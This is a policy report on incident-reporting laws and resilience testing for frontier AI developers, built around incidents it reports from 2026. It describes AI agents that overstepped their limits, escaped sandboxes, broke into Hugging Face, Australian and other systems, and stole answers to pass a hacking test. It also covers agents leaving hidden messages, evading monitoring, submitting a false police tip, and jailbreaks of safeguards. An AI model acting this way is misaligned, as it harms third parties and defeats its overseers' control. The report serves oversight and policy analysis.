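# Mandatory incident reporting and resilience testing for frontier AI developers

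## Frontier AI developers and what outsiders can see of them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. An incident report formally notifies an authority that a defined serious event has happened, such as a model evading its developer's control. As of December 2026, frontier developers have reporting duties in California and the European Union, and New York's law adds another from January 1, 2027. Some policymakers also want regular resilience tests, which check whether an organisation can detect a failure, contain it and recover from it. For AI developers, these tests are mostly voluntary or only proposed.

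### Who counts as a frontier developer

The laws identify frontier developers mainly by how much arithmetic it takes to train their models. Training means running data through a model and adjusting it repeatedly, and engineers can count the additions and multiplications involved. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,000 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips working together would take just under four months.

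*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that SB 53 applies to a developer once it has begun training a model of that size, even if it has not finished or released the model. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, the total includes later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in its first run and another 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold, although neither stage does so alone. The law covers only general models, which can be adapted to many kinds of task, so it would not apply to a very large weather-forecasting model.

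SB 53 sets stricter rules for "large" developers, those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a document on how they manage catastrophic risk, and they face fines if they depart from it. The EU's safety requirements start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's compute threshold, though the European AI Office can grant a waiver. A company may therefore have duties in Europe but none in California.

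Legislators use computation as a proxy for how much harm a model could do. A company can work out before training whether a model will cross the threshold, whereas nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do until it exists. But as training methods improve, a later model may reach the same abilities with fewer operations and fall below a fixed threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes thresholds as imperfect but often necessary and advises policymakers to keep the means to change both the number and the metric. SB 53 follows that advice in part by requiring the California Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend any changes.

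### Weights, agents, sandboxes and evaluations

Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without the developer's monitoring. For this reason, the reporting rules of both California and the EU cover theft of weights.

A model alone only produces outputs such as text. An AI agent is a model that can also act, for example by running programs, editing files or sending messages. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States and four allied countries issued guidance in May 2026, and the law firm Reed Smith's summary of it lists an agent's parts as a language model, tools, permissions, memory, and streams of data in and out. The permissions limit what an agent can reach if it goes wrong. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that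 agents inside AI companies were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. The agents did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement or stealth.

Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. Sandboxes are seldom completely sealed, because many tasks need some network access. In October 2026, three US agencies issued voluntary guidance recommending a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for the traffic, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also advise operators to design their controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit the gaps. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls,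 reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, the broadcaster CNA reports.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including things its developer would not want customers to do with it, such as mounting a cyberattack. Evaluators often need a version with few safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The EU's Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Kodama and Chen note that it calls for giving evaluators minimally guarded versions where security permits, and recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. Evaluation is therefore one of the times when a company runs a powerful model with reduced safeguards.

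### Models at work inside the company

Internal use means a developer's use of a model inside the company, including before its public release. Researchers define its scope differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts only systems that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at the work a model does, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. This second definition includes a model that is on sale to customers while also helping to build its successor. It seems to fit incident reporting better, because a fault in that work can still cause harm after the model goes on sale.

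Frontier AI developers use their newest models internally well before outsiders can examine them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the usual interval at weeks or months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, was available internally for at least six weeks before its announcement. In November 2026, Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relayed an Axios report that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones. Axios relied on more than two dozen unnamed people, but outsiders can inspect part of the story, in which a mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

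Developers may also apply weaker safeguards to the models they use internally. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which developers often use for research. Developers reason that they can accept more risk in return for better performance because they know their employees and control the environment. Internal systems may also have capabilities that no customer's chatbot would get, such as access to the company's private code or the ability to launch a training run. An error or hostile act there could carry over into the next model.

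Outsiders can learn about a released product from users who complain, researchers who test it, and journalists and competitors who look for faults. Internal use produces none of this information, and a regulator may not know that a system exists. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, since regulators need information to oversee internal systems and only oversight could compel companies to provide it. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

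Governments have so far obtained only partial substitutes. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer writes the summary, the state does not receive the underlying evaluation data, and the law provides no independent way to check the summary. CNA reported in September 2026 that no general federal law requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A June 2 executive order, described in R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. This period is counted back from a planned release, so a model that a company keeps for itself would never trigger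 it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn with a company's cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning before they answer, and non-public information on how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

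None of the four companies had a right to approve the published report, but any of them could have left the exercise without the public being told, and each could redact information about itself. METR acknowledges that needing good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements, and that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The exercise is good evidence that outside access is practicable, but it gives little indication of what an unwilling company would reveal.

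Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. Charnock and colleagues point out that figures on computing power can reveal business strategy, and that a detailed account of safeguards can help someone get round them. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted assessors through secure channels. This would protect most trade secrets, but they concede that a company would still be embarrassed if a regulator found its practices alarming.

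### Reporting, sharing and response

People often use "incident reporting" loosely for any safety information that leaves a company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates three activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026).

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, ahead of trouble | After a defined event, within a set time | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
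| Who informs whom | Companies, researchers and governments inform one another | Usually a company informs an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |

Suppose a developer's AI agent finds an unguarded route out of its sandbox and copies files from another firm's server. The engineers who cut off its access and look for anything it left behind are doing incident response. The notice the developer sends to a state agency is an incident report. If the developer describes the route to its competitors' security teams so they can close similar routes in their own systems, that is information sharing.

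The three can conflict. Companies will tell one another less if each disclosure might trigger a legal duty to report, so the Frontier Model Forum wants the channels kept separate. It also warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. An agency may receive a prompt, accurate notice but have no staff able to act on it.

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, several of which would have to file the reports. In its brief, the Forum favours narrow reporting duties and would generally leave near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not, to voluntary channels. One can distinguish near misses from incidents without agreeing that reporting them should be voluntary. Since March 2025, the members have had a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The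 Forum says the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements at member firms but does not describe them.

### Testing a model, a safeguard or an organisation

"Testing" is as ambiguous as "reporting". A capability evaluation tests a model by giving it tasks in areas such as programming or biology and recording how well it does them. The result indicates how dangerous the model might be without safeguards.

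Outsiders also test the safeguards around the model. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They also describe how British and American government testers examined non-public versions of the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use to screen for misuse. The testers found "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat such protections across a wide range of requests, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

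A resilience test examines an organisation's people and procedures as well as its technical controls. For example, a monitor may correctly raise an alarm at three in the morning, but the company may still fail to act because nobody on duty has the authority to halt an expensive training run. A drill might reveal this problem, while an evaluation of the model or an attack on the monitor would not. The simplest kind of drill is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through their response to an invented scenario. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute version in which participants role-play decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

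The US agencies' October 2026 guidance covers all of this, but none of it is compulsory. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists drills, independent external auditors, and mechanisms for quickly blocking or terminating an agent's activity among the recommended preparations. A company that follows the advice on technical controls but skips the drills will have tested its safeguards without testing its resilience.

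### "Super intelligence" in US federal documents

That guidance is titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The title can mislead because "super intelligence" (SI) is now the federal government's term for "artificial intelligence" (AI). President Donald Trump ordered agencies to make the change on September 29, 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the order defines SI as the same technologies that federal statute already calls AI. The order applies to websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, but agencies need not revise earlier regulations.

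Researchers and AI companies typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the October guidance uses "SI" for ordinary AI. An "SI control incident" is one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions in breach of its operator's limits or oversight. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "SI" and "AI" on the websites of several federal departments, while California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The federal centre for AI standards, called CAISI in earlier documents, is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

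## The AI incidents of 2026 and how they became known

### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had detected and stopped an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability they were taking.

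OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox with some safeguards off. In a later technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. From July 8, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face and other services had left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they used these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to gain administrator-level access to several groups of its servers.

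Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials and private data, including a file from one user's account. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. OpenAI said on July 28 that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the breach.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in the package software, and around May 26 an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert about agents probing the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the package software, responders found that someone had taken administrator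 control of it. They took it offline and tightened access, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face breach almost by accident. On July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led its staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside account. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that it had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server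 in its own investigation.

In its July 21 statement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. The alert was internal, but the technical report shows that the activity behind it played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face had already caught the intrusion and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, and it might have identified the source itself in time.

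Few victims would have been as well prepared as Hugging Face. It used AI to detect the intrusion in its security data and to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse it because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July the company had published a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

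OpenAI took longer to contain the incident than readers of the announcement might assume. The company blocked ExploitGym on July 20 but did not stop all training and use of the main model involved until July 25. On July 29, it found and shut down another version from the same model family.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

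All three cases occurred in tests run with Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise, at least at first:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
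- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped once it identified the target as real.

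The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so at least one went unnoticed for 85 days or more. Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27, three days after finding the incidents, and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything. The registry's security systems had removed the malicious package automatically, and Anthropic later told the registry's staff about the incident.

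A wider review of 481 million transcripts found a fourth case, and all four occurred in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. In a later assessment, Anthropic identified two recurring alignment problems. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The two accounts are compatible, since an operational failure can expose alignment problems, but the first was milder. A regulator that received only the July account would have had an incomplete picture of the cause. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR access to transcripts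 and employees for an independent investigation.

### Visa applications and a false homicide tip

Anthropic next extended its search to tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. It published the results on October 9 as *Investigating unintended model actions*. Most of the cases were less serious than the July break-ins, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. One model exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, and another accessed public records that normally cost money. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to "persistence", its word for a model working around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

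Claude had also submitted 20 visa applications through a live US State Department website. A department spokesman said that all were incomplete and that the department processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet PJ Media, reports that a State Department official dated 19 of the applications to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. If those dates are right, more than 13 months passed between the first 19 applications and October 8, when Anthropic contacted officials.

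The cause of the visa applications is less certain than some coverage implies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) attributes them to a practice form that failed to load, after which the model found the real form and submitted it. Anthropic did report a case like that, but it withheld the names of the agencies, including, as PJ Media points out, the one that received the form. The practice form and the visa applications may belong to the same episode, but there is not enough public evidence to tell.

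On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip suggesting that the sender had seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them.

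Press reports that the tip went undetected for 72 days are correct. According to the police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the department on October 7, nine days later and 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, so a shorter notification deadline would have shortened the delay by nine days at most.

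### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions, retrieved public and non-public files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

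Before accessing that portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* lists the institute and two state agencies as possibly affected, though nobody had confirmed this when the breach became public.

OpenAI's email to the agency arrived about 83 days after the Medicare breach, one day less than the widely quoted 84. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from June 18, the date of the breach in the United States, to September 10, the date the email arrived in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more precise timeline, drawn from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. The breach took place at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, and the email arrived at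 2.42 a.m. on September 10, Australian time.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell the victim. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government Website, Albanese Says* reports that OpenAI said it spent the second period validating the facts and establishing what information the agent had accessed. A search that large may well produce false alarms that need checking, but Anthropic notified its July victims within three days of finding the break-ins, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. OpenAI could have sent Australia a provisional warning and supplied the details later.

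The Australian government caused further delays. OpenAI had emailed a public mailbox for security tips that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked once a day. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach publicly on September 24, Australian time. He criticised OpenAI for its slowness and for using the public mailbox, and said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

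On September 16, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, together with six reports. None appeared to cover the Australian breach, which the company had known about for more than a month. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons, but aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying technical details can protect a victim whose system is still vulnerable, but it also means the public may hear about harmless misbehaviour before it hears about a break-in.

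### Google, Meta and cases found by outsiders

Much less is public about Google and Meta. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security vendor Mitiga writes that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The executive gives no exact dates and does not explain how the breach became known, so it is unclear how much of the four months passed before discovery and how much between discovery and disclosure. This makes the figure weaker evidence than those for Philadelphia and Australia. The article also names Meta among the developers that disclosed incidents, but describes no Meta case.

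The same executive estimated that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October. That total is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed nearly 20 separate episodes, but it depends on what counts as one case. The 20 visa applications could count as one case or as 20, and Opus 4.7 attacked a single company over four test runs. The executive's own tally of more than 80 has the same problem, and the article does not list the cases behind it.

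In early August, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions during its safety tests. These ranged from hacking a website to tricking real people online, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. The institute said it had not told the models to avoid the internet. It was also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute ran the tests itself, so the case is weak evidence that a government body could spot an incident inside a developer. It does show that official evaluators can cause incidents and may need their own reporting rules.

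Independent researchers have occasionally detected incidents from outside the developer. The research lab Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language news report. The link is uncertain because an outside observer can see the traffic but not the developer's records of which agent sent it.

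People can also cause incidents. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use Mythos Preview and other models beyond their assigned work. The flaw had allowed this access for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors took no model weights or customer data.

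### Who found the incidents

Developers found most of the well-documented cases, usually by searching old records. Much of that searching began only after Hugging Face caught an intruder and OpenAI admitted responsibility. Anthropic had the evidence of its April incident for months before looking for it. Complete transcripts made the later discoveries possible but did not provide timely warnings.

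Victims had little reason to suspect an AI developer, because a false tip looks like spam and an incomplete visa application looks like a mistake. Evidence can also be deleted before victims learn of an incident. The Mitiga executive notes that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Services Australia would have had about a week after OpenAI's email to save its records from June.

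Developers predominate partly because they hold the records, and only they can search millions of transcripts. Cases that nobody notices go uncounted, so a developer that searches thoroughly will seem to have more incidents than one that does not look.

The table groups the main cases by who first found them. Whether the law required anyone to report them is a separate question.

| Found by | Incident | Developer | Time before discovery | Time from discovery to telling the victim |
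|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic | At least 85 days for the earliest | 3 days |
| Developer | Services Australia breach | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Developer | False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 72 days | 9 days |
| Developer | 20 visa applications | Anthropic | About 13 months for the first 19 | About two weeks or less |
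| Victim | Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | Days for Hugging Face; 9 days for OpenAI | Same day, once OpenAI made the link |
| Outside researcher | Failed attack on US Education Department site | Presumed to be OpenAI | Not public | Not public |
| Outside tip | Contractors' unauthorised use of models | Anthropic | Several weeks | Not applicable |
| Government evaluator | Unauthorised actions in UK tests | Anthropic and OpenAI | Not public | Not public |
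| Unclear | Breach of three companies | Google | About four months until Google confirmed it | Not public |

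## What the laws count as a reportable incident

A developer must report an AI incident only if it meets a legal definition, and the definitions differ widely. California, New York and Illinois share a definition that covers very few events without a death or injury. The EU definition covers more kinds of harm, and the EU's Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of model weights. Voluntary federal guidance and three bills in the US House of Representatives also cover some events that harm no one.

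### Four categories in three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definition almost word for word. An event qualifies if it falls into any one of four categories:

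- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

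"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information already public elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government.

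A single injury is therefore enough if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control, but property damage counts only above $1 billion. If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of business records without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report the incident only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the last category describes.

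The injury requirement also removes most of the practical value of the rule on weights. A thief would have to put the stolen model to harmful use before anyone got hurt, perhaps months later, and the developer might never learn of the connection. These laws therefore don't require the developer to report anything when the theft is discovered, which is when a warning would be most useful. They have a faster procedure for imminent risks of death or serious injury, but it applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident.

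None of the three laws defines "loss of control". They cover unreleased models, since no incident category requires the model to have been released and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but some duties, including independent audits, begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

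The laws differ in how sure a developer must be before it has to report. California's duty begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the duty can begin earlier, when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A developer in those states could not wait for its investigation to end before reporting if early evidence already supported that belief.

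### The Hugging Face breach under the deception category

Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the breach with the states' shared definition and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The breach caused no physical injury and limited financial harm, which rules out the three categories that require actual harm. The remaining category, deception of the developer, applies only if all of its elements are present.

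The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got round its restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that the public accounts in July did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents left the sandbox through an unknown software flaw, which defeated a control but may not have deceived anyone at OpenAI. They later used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, but the statute covers only deception of the developer.

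OpenAI's later technical report adds some evidence of evasion. Agents left messages for one another in the package software, perhaps to conceal them, or perhaps because it was the only shared space they could reach. The report does show that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls, because the sandbox was meant to keep them off the internet.

The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. A developer could argue that a hacking test such as ExploitGym elicits hacking. But as far as Arnold and Llerena know, ExploitGym's designers wanted agents to attack assigned targets in a controlled environment and did not plan for an attack on a real company.

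The hardest element to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach resembled two of the statute's routes to catastrophe, since agents that had evaded their developer's control carried out a cyberattack with little human oversight, but it fell far short of the required scale. Someone would have to argue that the breach revealed a greater chance of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage than people had reason to expect before it. Arnold and Llerena consider that link weak. They also note that most improvements in a model's abilities increase its potential for harm, so a broad reading would make almost any advance count. The statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase.

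Arnold and Llerena therefore leave the question open, though the answer seems to be "probably not." Their broader objection to the category is that a developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or what the event implies about future risk, until someone has investigated, yet the report is meant to start that investigation. The "reasonable belief" wording in New York and Illinois helps only slightly, because the developer still needs some evidence for every element.

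### The EU's serious incidents

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

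Article 55 applies this definition to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models. They must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The Act's threshold for harm is much lower than the American states'. It has no equivalent of the $1 billion minimum, so the $900 million loss of business records would almost certainly count as serious harm to property. The definition also covers harm caused indirectly, such as when a person acts on bad advice from an AI system. But it does not mention deception or loss of control, so a model could deceive its developer for months without causing a serious incident if none of the listed harms followed.

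The Code of Practice adds a category that Article 3(49) does not list, which Kodama and Chen describe as a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights. Developers that sign the Code must report the theft of weights even if nobody has misused the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, but Meta has not and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. If someone stole Meta's weights, the company might argue that the theft was not a serious incident until it led to one of the harms in Article 3(49). A regulator could reply that the theft was itself serious harm to property.

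Signatories also have to look for incidents beyond their own systems. They must monitor sources including press reports, research papers and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

The Hugging Face breach probably meets the Code's test. The agents gained administrator-level access to servers and took private code and credentials, which most security professionals would call a serious breach. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This could exempt the research model behind most of the activity, but it is unlikely to exempt the whole event because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin only in August 2026, a month after the breach, although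 the signatories had been expected to follow the Code for almost a year.

### Control incidents in the federal guidance

The October 2026 guidance from NIST (the federal standards institute), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) defines an incident by an agent's conduct instead of the harm it causes. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight.

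The word "implicit" extends the definition to unwritten limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Its operator could still argue that the task implicitly banned sending invented evidence to murder investigators. It is less clear whether the action was "significant", because the police website filtered out the tip as spam.

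National Law Review distinguishes control incidents, which the AI system causes, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. The guidance also gives examples that have little to do with hacking, such as unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outsiders and misuse of physical machinery.

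An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" told the agent to take it, according to The Vanguard USA. This excludes much of what attackers can make an agent do. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. If the hidden text told an agent to send customer records to a stranger, and the agent obeyed, the agencies would treat the action as instructed. They treat the actions of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way.

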